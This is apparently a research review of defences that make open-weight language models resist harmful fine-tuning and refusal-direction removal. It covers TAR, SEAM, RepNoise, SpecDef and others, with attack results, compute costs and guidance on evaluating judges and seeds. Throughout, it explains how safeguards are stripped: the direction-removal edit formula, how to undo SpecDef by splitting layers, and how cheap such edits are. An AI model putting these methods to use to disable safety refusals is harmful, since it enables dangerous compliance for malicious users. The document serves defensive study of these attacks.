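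The table shows the harmfulness and ability of Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples at different learning rates (the step size η). Harmfulness is a classifier's average score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average score on four standard tests, where random guessing would score roughly 25 to 30.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
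|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, the SEAM model produced strings of "the", "to" and punctuation. Further training on 10,000 examples, repeated 50 times, did not restore coherent text. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and ability stays above 30. No attack in their main series on Llama 2 met both criteria. Attacks on two newer Llama models met them at one learning rate each, with harmfulness of 12.6 and 17.5, compared with about 78 for the undefended versions at the same rates.

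The SEAM paper also tests attackers who know about the defence. One adds ordinary examples to preserve the model's ability, another adds noise to the gradients, a third reverses SEAM's loss, and a fourth freezes the middle layers. SEAM mostly resisted these attacks, all of which still train the model.

An edit doesn't have to follow the harmful gradient. In the example with two weights, the change Δ = (−0.06, −0.08) is as large as the fine-tuning step. It lowers the harmful loss by 0.06 and leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0. A model with billions of weights has far more directions like this. Fine-tuning attackers who added ordinary examples were in effect looking for one and didn't find it, so such directions may be hard to reach by training. But someone who removes a refusal direction computes it from recorded activity, without using either gradient,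 and SEAM's loss doesn't constrain what that removal does to the model. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that direction removal worked on SEAM.

### Scrambling harmful activity and flattening the harmful slope

In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise, which tries to remove the internal representations of harmful content that an attacker would build on. The defender trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. The researchers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fine-tuning with a high learning rate could break the defense.

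Booster, from the same year, aims to make a model learn little from harmful examples. The defender simulates a small step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step lowers its loss on harmful examples. It was designed for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where an attacker might hide a few harmful examples in an ordinary dataset. An attacker in that setting never has the weights and so couldn't edit them. Wang and colleagues point out that someone with an open-weight model can also choose the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), which makes them a stronger attacker.

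### Rerunning the original tests

The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, a bigger claim than the later version made. That December, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) released the first version of their critique, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the original attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models, using only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their models could resist.

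Five runs of each attack on RepNoise used the same checkpoint, code, data and scoring, and differed only in the random order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. An attacker could therefore beat the defence by repeating the attack a few times. TAR also did worse under repeated runs. Other small changes altered the results drastically, including another implementation of the same training procedure, a slightly different learning-rate schedule, and a new prompt template in the test.

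Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults. First, the harmless text they had used to preserve ability contained much of the biology that the model was supposed to lose, so certain prompts could still draw it out. Retraining on cleaned data fixed this. Second, a software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. After correcting this, they confirmed that protection at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the examples. They accepted most of the criticism but maintain that protection is consistent up to 500 steps, and they now report averages over three seeds.

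Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time. They recommend that developers of safeguards either state similar limits or test against every way of changing the weights. They point out that the RepNoise developers had not tested against pruning. They also credit both teams for stating which attackers they considered.

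Later results suggest even the 500-step claim depends on the conditions. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied ten existing defences to Llama 3.1 8B and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60%. The paper used ELM, which removes knowledge but has no special protection against fine-tuning, as the comparison.

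| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Not reached in 510 steps | Not reached in 510 steps | 120 |
| 0.000005 | 126 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.00001 | 66 | 30 | 23 |
| 0.00003 | 66 | 33 | 20 |

TAR did well at the lowest learning rate, with accuracy still at 31% after 510 steps. But the attacker chooses the rate, and at the four ordinary rates the protection was gone after 66 to 126 steps. The attack still took about three times as long against TAR as against ELM. The two groups used different versions of Llama and may have trained on different text, which could explain part of the gap between 66 steps and 500. Among the other defences, only a model whose developers had filtered dangerous text out of its pretraining data lasted clearly longer.

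One response has been to simulate longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long fine-tuning attack, keeps the total change in the weights, δ, and then trains the model to answer safely both with and without δ added:

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

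Reusing the same δ for many training steps makes it practical to compute the long attack. One test fine-tuned all the weights of a small Qwen model on harmful answers. The attack success rate was 18% with PATCHER, 57% with Booster and 91% with TAR. It was 56% with ordinary safety training, so Booster made almost no difference and TAR made the model more vulnerable. PATCHER's advantage was much smaller after training on another harmful dataset, where the rate was 71% with PATCHER and 76% with ordinary safety training.

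δ is a weight difference, like the result of subtracting one checkpoint from another, so PATCHER comes closer than the other methods to training a model to resist arithmetic on its weights. However, every δ in its training comes from fine-tuning, and direction removal may change the weights in a very different way.

### Making every training step too large

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, then proved that attackers can undo it. They view all these methods as attempts to slow training, and consider three ways to do so. A defender could put the model at a point from which training can't improve it, but such points are rare, and training with some randomness escapes them. A defender could move the weights far from where the attacker wants them, but a pretrained model already contains most of what harmful training needs. The remaining option is to make the loss so steeply curved that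 any training step of normal size overshoots.

Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing what the model computes. Suppose that part of a model multiplies its input, here 1, by *a* and then by *b*, and an attacker trains *b* to bring the output *ab* to some target. With half the squared error as the loss, each training step multiplies the remaining error by

$$1 - \eta a^2$$

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, each training step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.9, so the error shrinks steadily. If the defender replaces *a* with 1,000 and *b* with 0.001, the product is still 1 and the model gives the same output, but the same step now multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 1,000,000 = −99,999. To make the error shrink, the attacker would need a learning rate below 0.000002, and language models often learn nothing from steps that small.

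In a real model, a matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) take the place of *a*. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least as large as a quantity that grows with the largest of them. SpecDef splits a matrix *W* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. It multiplies the largest ones by a factor α, which turns Σ into Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer *C* straight after the inflated matrix to cancel the change:

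$$\tilde{W} = U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top, \qquad C\tilde{W} = W$$

SpecDef needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS takes less than 15 seconds. In the main tests, Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With a multiplier (α) of 10,000, attempts to restore the biology knowledge wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate tried. Ordinary test scores stayed within a point of the original even with multipliers as high as a billion. Three optimisers designed to cope with curvature also failed once α was high enough. SpecDef blocks all training, so it also prevents honest users from doing harmless fine-tuning.

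Rosati and colleagues note that an attacker who spots the extra layers can multiply them back in, since *C* times the inflated matrix is the original *W*. They also prove a more general result, because a defender might find a way to hide the inflation. If the largest singular value of any layer is *M*, the attacker can split each layer into *k* layers that together do the same job, none with a singular value above *M*^(1/*k*). For example, a factor of 1,000,000 becomes three factors of 100. For a model of *n* layers this adds at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, so the overhead grows in proportion to the size of the model. Raising α doesn't help the defender much, because the number of extra layers grows only with its logarithm.

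The experiments agree with the theorem. With one layer inflated by a factor of 100,000, the attacker had to add one layer before training worked again. A factor of a million required two extra layers, and a factor of a billion required three. Inflating every layer increases the computation the attack needs. For a model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef multiplied the number of weights by four to ten, depending on α. At the upper end, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which a small laboratory could still manage.

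Another theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under assumptions that Rosati and colleagues consider standard for language models, inflating the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's behaviour. They conclude that an attacker can undo any defence that works by controlling how fast training converges. This may not cover SEAM, which aims to make training destructive and not just slow.

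Splitting a layer in this way is arithmetic on the weights, but it doesn't remove any refusals because the model computes exactly what it did before. The attacker splits the layers to fine-tune the model afterwards, so the attack as a whole is a fine-tuning attack.

To remove a direction, the attacker wouldn't need to split anything. SpecDef leaves the model's activity unchanged, so contrast prompts give the same average activity and the same refusal direction. Where an inflated matrix used to write to the residual stream, the extra layer *C* now does, so the attacker can remove the direction from *C* instead. This follows from the algebra, but Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef only against various kinds of training.

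### What counts as the price of an attack

The table shows what each group's method is designed to resist, how the group measures an attacker's effort, and how it treats an attacker who takes no gradient steps.

| Method | Attack that the defender simulates | Unit of attacker cost | Attacker who takes no gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tuning runs of 64 steps | Fine-tuning steps, usually 500 | Outside the tests; named as future work |
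| SEAM | The gradient of harmful fine-tuning | Harmful examples, learning rate and steps | Outside the stated threat; one edit tried in an appendix |
| RepNoise | None; the defender scrambles activity on harmful text | Harmful examples and learning rate | Outside the stated threat |
| Booster | A small step of harmful fine-tuning | Share of harmful examples in a customer's data | Not considered; the attacker has no access to the weights |
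| SpecDef | None; the defender makes all training unstable | Steps to converge, and extra layers needed to undo the defence | Considered only as preparation for training |

Kuo and colleagues trace the focus on fine-tuning attacks to an assumption that attackers must teach a model harmful behaviour, though they often don't need to. The abstract of *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, calls robustness to harmful fine-tuning "an incomplete notion of tamper-resistance". The assumption is more reasonable for methods that remove knowledge than for methods that protect only refusals. TAR is mainly used to keep a model from relearning biology, and an edit can't restore knowledge that is really gone. When a method protects only refusals, the knowledge is still in the model, and an edit that removes the refusals lets the model use it in its answers.

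An attacker who trains a model needs about three times as much computation per token as one who only runs it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 16 billion operations per token to run it and 48 billion to train it.

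| Task | Tokens | Operations | Time at 10¹⁴ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activity on 256 prompts of 50 tokens | 12,800 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds |
| Scoring 200 trial edits on 10,000 tokens each | 2 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 40 hours |

The first row gives the computation needed to estimate a refusal direction from that many prompts. Removing the direction from the weights adds almost nothing, because it takes about four operations for each weight changed. Editing all 8 billion would take no more computation than running the model on two tokens. The second row is a search for the best version of the edit. The third is roughly the computation for 5,000 training steps, each using 64 texts of about 940 tokens, which corresponds to the strongest claim made for TAR. The speed in the last column is realistic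 for one data-centre graphics processor, although writing replies one token at a time is less efficient.

By this count, the long fine-tuning attack takes about 450 times as much compute as the search and 70,000 times as much as the recording. But fine-tuning can also take less compute than the search. Fine-tuning a model of this size on the 1,000 harmful examples in the standard attack on SEAM, at 200 tokens each, would take about 10¹⁶ operations, a third as many as the search. Against an undefended model, an attacker could reasonably choose either method.

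A good defence against fine-tuning moves the attacker from that short run towards the third row of the table, a rise of about a thousandfold. The first two rows stay the same because they contain no training steps for the defence to lengthen or spoil. A defence measured by the training steps it adds therefore guarantees no resistance to edits. It might still stop one if training the defence happens to change how the model represents refusal. Kuo and colleagues found that direction removal worked less well on TAR than on SEAM, but neither method's stated guarantee covers that outcome.

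Qi and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues both distinguish safety from security. A safeguard can be worth having because it keeps ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model when they fine-tune it. Slowing or destabilising harmful training may achieve that even if a determined attacker can get round it. But people remove a refusal direction deliberately, and they can choose the easiest method that works.

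## How can one tell whether a defence held?

Two groups removed a single refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, which had no defence against this, and got very different results. A developer testing a defence under the conditions that gave the lower result could have reported success even if the defence had no effect, so a low result means little without the details of the test.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

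These tests produce thousands of replies, so a program usually labels them. The simplest kind searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Other judges are language models that read the request and the reply. To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample and compute Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the labels match, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If a person and a program each call 90% of replies refusals, they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they match on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. Kappa can also look poor even when agreement is high, if almost every reply belongs in one class. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, people rating coherence agreed on 85.2% of replies,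 but kappa was 0.24 because nearly all the replies were coherent.

Young cites kappa scores from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark by Tinghao Xie and colleagues. Keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and judges fine-tuned on human labels about 0.81. On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 2, the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used, scored 0.41, little better than keyword matching. The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because their training data included human judgements of replies to each of the benchmark's unsafe requests.

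A judge's agreement with human labels varies a good deal with the replies being judged. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. The fine-tuned judge from *SORRY-Bench* reached a kappa of 0.80, about the same as between two people, and keyword matching reached 0.54. On another test set, Joad and colleagues measured 0.80 for keyword matching and 0.93 for WildGuard. A kappa from one test set therefore doesn't establish that a judge is reliable on another.

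Keyword matching can undercount or overcount refusals. In the biosecurity study, it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. Missed refusals make an attack look stronger than it is. On Young's 42 edited models, keyword matching over the full reply gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long, compliant answers often included a disclaimer. Agreement between the two methods fell from a kappa of 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones.

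Nobody labelled those replies by hand, so it isn't certain which judge was right. The closest check is in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), where WildGuard's labels matched a person's on 525 of 540 replies from an undefended model and five defended ones. But those defences were against jailbreak prompts, and no attacker had edited the models.

Which judge is wrong more often can also depend on the defence. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared keyword matching with a language-model judge on two defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and settled each disagreement by reading the reply. One version used their own defence, also called INSEP, which makes activity on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. The judges disagreed on 54 of its replies, and in 37 of these the language-model judge had called a harmful answer a refusal. The other version used ART, which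 trains a model to keep refusing after direction removal. The judges disagreed on 180 of its replies, and 163 of these were evasive replies, such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do", that keyword matching had counted as compliance.

A reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. Of the replies from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, a second classifier labelled 75.1% as harmful. Measuring only the fall in refusals therefore overstates how much harmful help an attacker gets.

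### Refusing or just broken

A model that produces gibberish, or refuses everything, never helps with a harmful request, so it gets an excellent harm score. To catch this, Brugere and colleagues combine several measures:

$$\text{Composite} = (1 - \text{Harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

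Harm is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, for how far the attacked model complied with harmful requests. Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Their clearest example is latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activity. On Llama 3.2 1B, LAT had a mean harm score of 0.003 over five attacks, the lowest of any defence they tested on that model. But it also refused 86.8% of harmless test prompts, and its MMLU score was 0.309, compared with 0.467 for the undefended model. Its composite is

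$$0.997 \times 0.132 \times \frac{0.309}{0.467} = 0.087$$

The undefended model had a mean harm score of 0.60, but its composite score was 0.376 because it remained useful. LAT would have ranked first on harm score alone.

Taking the minimum of the three behaviour measures stops a model from offsetting constant refusals with fluency. The MMLU term is less strict, because random guessing scores about 0.25 and a model that had lost all its knowledge would still keep over half the MMLU credit (0.25 / 0.467 = 0.54). Multiplying the terms also assumes a trade-off between safety and usefulness that not every developer would choose. It is therefore better to publish the separate measures alongside the composite.

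Che and colleagues found a similar problem with TAR. They tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology, and the best tampering attack raised TAR's accuracy on the test questions to only 36%, compared with 57% to 71% for the other seven. But TAR's conversation score was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so they reasonably conclude that TAR's resistance to fine-tuning is unremarkable.

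A test also needs to measure the model's quality both before and after an attack. If the model is already incoherent before the attack, the defence has made it unusable. Incoherence that appears only after the attack may mean the defence worked, and SEAM is designed to produce it.

### How successes are counted

An attacker can make many edited copies of a model, and Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a request if any of up to 96 copies answered it. This can make a weak attack look strong. If each copy answered 5% of requests independently of the others, the 96 copies together would answer 1 − 0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 99% of them. Real copies tend to fail on the same requests, so the effect is smaller. They acknowledge that a full search may overstate the strength of a single attack, so they also tried smaller sets of copies, chosen at random or by their success on separate prompts, and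 found that direction removal remained effective.

Young instead chose one copy in advance and tested only that one. This better measures a copy that someone shares online. Counting success on any copy better reflects an attacker who wants one answer and can compare many replies, although someone who needs help with a dangerous task may not be able to tell which reply is correct.

Researchers face a similar choice when they test several attacks. The table gives the harm scores that Brugere and colleagues measured for Qwen3 14B, with and without LAT.

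| Attack | Undefended | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain direction removal | 0.647 | 0.813 |
| Direction removal with an offset | 0.749 | 0.007 |
| Removal of several directions | 0.413 | 0.010 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.928 | 0.450 |
| Prefilling | 0.475 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.642 | 0.257 |
| Worst | 0.928 | 0.813 |

LAT removes more than half of the harm on average across the attacks tested. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and plain direction removal works better on the LAT model than on the undefended one. Adding weak attacks to the test would lower the mean without making the model safer. The mean does indicate how many kinds of attack a defence covers, but a claim about security should rest on the worst result. Many published claims rest on too few attacks to establish either figure for this class of edit. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the original tests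 of eight earlier defences and found that none had used more than one attack based on direction removal.

Random seeds affect both the outcome of an edit, as Young's repeated searches showed, and the defence itself. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence with three seeds and repeated most of the edits with three more. One defence, AMRA, which disguises the refusal direction, had a mean composite of 0.416 on Qwen2.5-7B with a standard error of 0.197, so the same training method can produce a fairly good model or a poor one.

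An average over training seeds measures how well a defence method works across training runs, but a developer releases one checkpoint, and users need to know how that one performs. An average over attack seeds understates the danger from an attacker who reruns the edit and keeps the best copy.

### Whether the attacker measures again

A test that reuses the refusal direction from the undefended model can show only that the defence moved refusal to a different direction. Suppose refusal moves from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Removing the old direction leaves the new one intact, so the defended model still refuses. But an attacker who runs the contrast prompts through the defended model can find the new direction and remove it.

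Brugere and colleagues ran their attacks on the defended models, but the results still depended on what the attacker searched. The INSEP defence reduces the gap between the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who estimated the direction at that token got a harm score of 0.039, while estimating it at the previous token gave 0.128. An attacker who could search over layers and the last five positions reached 0.328, compared with 0.795 on the undefended model. Extending the defence to all five positions reduced the 0.328 to 0.133.

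That attacker is still not fully adaptive. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and most of their attacks used contrast prompts similar to those used to train the defence. In one test on the same small model, they used unrelated contrast prompts, and the harm score stayed at 0.033. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts, but an attacker who designs an edit around the defence might do better.

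### Why prompts alone are not enough

Prompt tests can only put a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, since an untried prompt may produce worse behaviour. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. They borrow the engineering principle of testing a structure under more stress than it should meet in use. For a model that people can reach only through prompts, changing the weights or internal activity provides that extra stress.

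Researchers tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that developers had trained to forget dangerous biology. One method, representation rerouting, had cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, so testing with prompt attacks alone would have made the knowledge look almost gone.

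On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. On 60, it also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Tampering results also helped predict how each version would do against its worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 using prompt attacks alone to 0.83 when tampering attacks were included.

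This pattern was observed in a single family of models and is not guaranteed to hold. It also means something different for open weights. A tampering test tends to overestimate the danger from an attacker who can only write prompts, because that attacker can't tamper with the weights. Someone who holds the weights can, so the strongest attack in a test again gives only a lower limit on the danger.

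Testing a defence against one type of tampering can't replace testing it against another. Che and colleagues' tests included pruning but not direction removal. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps, all seven ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score. After weight edits, the same models' worst harm scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.70, so the fine-tuning test was almost no help in identifying which defences resist edits.

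### What a credible claim must report

Young proposes a minimum audit for tests of refusal removal. Together with the problems above, it suggests that anyone claiming resistance to training-free edits should report:

- **Judges:** refusals and harmful answers separately, from at least two automatic judges, with a human check on replies from edited copies. Young suggests labelling 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree.
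- **Quality:** coherence, directness, over-refusal and ability, before and after the attack.
- **Attacks:** the result of each one, including the worst, with at least one direction-based edit and one that refits whole matrices.
- **Counting:** whether success means one copy chosen in advance or any of several, and whether the prompts used to choose it were separate from the test prompts.
- **Seeds:** results from at least two, for both the defence and the attack.
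- **The attacker's knowledge and budget:** whether they estimated the direction on the defended model, what they searched, and whether they designed the edit around the defence.
- **A baseline:** the undefended model's results under the same attacks and judges.

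## Do defences against fine-tuning stop edits made without training?

Training a model to resist fine-tuning could change how it represents refusal, and so make a refusal direction harder to remove. For this reason, Brugere and colleagues included Booster, a defence against fine-tuning, in their tests of direction removal. The most detailed evidence comes from Kuo and colleagues, who tested TAR and SEAM. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM makes a model lose its abilities if someone trains it on harmful answers.

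### Direction removal against TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues applied both defences themselves, to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and to small Qwen and Gemma models. To balance needless refusals against harmful compliance, they used a version of TAR that simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original. Their version may therefore be weaker than the one TAR's developers tested.

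For the attack, they estimated a refusal direction *r* in each layer, from activity at the last token of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then edited the output matrices of attention and the MLP in one layer at a time:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, r\,(r^\top W)$$

With α = 1, this is ordinary direction removal. With α = 2, it reverses the component along the refusal direction *r*, so a layer output with a component of 2.2 now has one of −2.2. Combining three values of α with 32 layers gave the 96 edited copies of the 8-billion-weight model, and a harmful answer from any of them counted as a success.

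The table shows attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests. "Both" means prefilling the replies of the edited copies.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
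| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench, and only 12 points on BeaverTails. TAR did much better on BeaverTails and AdvBench. But on HarmBench, TAR made the model less safe even before any attack. The TAR model answered 29% of the requests, four times as many as the undefended model.

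An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defences have not moved beyond "shallow alignment". The term usually means that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If that were the main weakness of these 8-billion-weight models, prefilling should have worked well, but it raised success on the defended models by at most 9 points. Although every request used the same prefilled words and more elaborate wording might do better, the results suggest that the defended models' refusals depend more on a removable direction than on their opening words.

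### How much 96 attempts matter

Kuo and colleagues also calculated the success rate for smaller numbers of copies, chosen at random.

| Requests | Defence | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 16 | 39 | 73 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 16 | 49 | 96 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 22 | 56 | 93 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 12 | 19 | 26 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 35 | 52 | 68 |
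| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | 52 | 66 | 77 |

A single random copy did little better than the unedited model in most rows, so the 96% for SEAM on AdvBench doesn't mean that one shared edited checkpoint would answer 96% of such requests.

But attackers can test copies instead of choosing one at random. An average of about 4% could mean that nearly every copy answers a few requests, or that five copies answer 70% each and the other 91 answer none. In the second case, an attacker could find a good copy with a handful of test prompts. The attack remained effective when Kuo and colleagues chose copies by their success on separate prompts, which suggests that some copies are much better than average.

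In other respects this attack was fairly weak, because it edited only one layer in each copy and its search covered only the last token of the prompt. An attacker who edited every layer might need fewer copies.

The two tables give different results for TAR. With all 96 copies, the rate on HarmBench is 33% in one table and 77% in the other. On AdvBench, it is 62% and 68%. The latest version of the paper still contains both sets of figures without explaining the difference. They can't describe the same experiment, because five random copies reach 52% on HarmBench, and adding more copies can't lower the rate to 33%. The 77% at least fits the other figures in its row. If it is right, TAR's apparent resistance on HarmBench mostly disappears.

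### Other sizes and families

Kuo and colleagues repeated the attack on smaller models and other model families, using BeaverTails. The table gives the percentage success rate of direction removal alone.

| Model | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 68 | 38 | 16 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 59 | 41 | 22 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 85 | 73 | 26 |
| Qwen, 1–2 billion weights | 70 | 16 | 26 |
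| Gemma, 1 billion weights | 93 | 80 | 76 |

TAR resisted direction removal much better than SEAM only on Llama. On Gemma the two defences did about equally badly, and on Qwen SEAM did better. SEAM lost this advantage when the attacker also prefilled the reply, which raised the attack's success rate on Qwen to 63% against SEAM and 30% against TAR. Prefilling alone raised the rate against SEAM on Qwen from 1% to 34%.

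Small differences in this table mean little. The paper gives three rates for direction removal on the smallest Llama with SEAM (23%, 38% and 43%), so measurements of what seems to be the same condition can differ by 20 points.

### The same attack under another judge

In a later experiment, Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with direction removal on Llama 3.1 8B, using new BeaverTails requests and a different automatic judge. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. They included Vaccine, a 2024 defence that trains a model so that small disturbances change its internal activity less. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

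| Model | Fine-tuning | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |

TAR's rate under direction removal was 26% in the main experiment but is 83% here. The undefended model's rate rose by only 14 points, so a more lenient judge can't fully explain TAR's increase unless it scored TAR's replies very differently. The requests also changed, and the defence's training may have too. Whatever the cause, 26% is not a reliable estimate of TAR's rate under direction removal.

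Defences against fine-tuning also protected slightly against direction removal. TAR and Vaccine, which reduced the success of fine-tuning most, lowered the success of direction removal by 16 and 20 points, but the models still answered at least 79% of the requests. The two columns are harder to compare because direction removal probably again had up to 96 attempts at each request.

The SEAM row may reflect a version of the defence that never worked properly. SEAM is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning, but in Kuo and colleagues' test it lowered the success rate by only 3 points. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, SEAM held the harmfulness score to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The two tests used different models, training data and judges, which could also explain the gap. Wang and colleagues found that direction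 removal worked on their own version of SEAM too.

### Why TAR did better on Llama

Kuo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the residual stream. They ran edited copies of the models on harmful and harmless prompts, generated 128 tokens for each prompt, and recorded the layer 15 activations at the last token. They plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variance.

In the edited copy of the undefended 1-billion-weight Llama, harmful and harmless prompts produced clearly different activity before the reply began. As the model wrote, its activity on the harmful prompts it answered became more like its activity on harmless ones. The model refused every harmful prompt for which the activity stayed distinct. It also refused several for which the activity had shifted, so the shift alone was not enough to make it comply.

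The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was widest in the edited TAR model, narrower in the SEAM model and narrowest in the undefended model. The models with wider gaps also resisted direction removal better. Kuo and colleagues therefore suggest that a model refuses more reliably if it keeps distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They think TAR's simulated attacks encourage this more than SEAM's training does.

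This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. By the 128th token, each model is partway through either a refusal or an answer, and the two kinds of text would themselves produce different activity. A model that refuses more would therefore show a wider gap even if the gap did not cause the refusals. Recording activity before the reply begins, or changing the gap directly, would give better evidence.

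TAR may also have done better partly because it damaged the model. The table shows how much each defence damaged Llama 3.1 8B, and the effect of a single edit chosen in advance. ROUGE-L measures how closely a reply's wording follows a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| ROUGE-L before the edit | 31.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
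| ROUGE-L after the edit | 34.5 | 35.1 | 21.6 |
| MMLU before the edit (%) | 68.0 | 63.0 | 47.4 |
| MMLU after the edit (%) | 67.0 | 61.5 | 48.4 |

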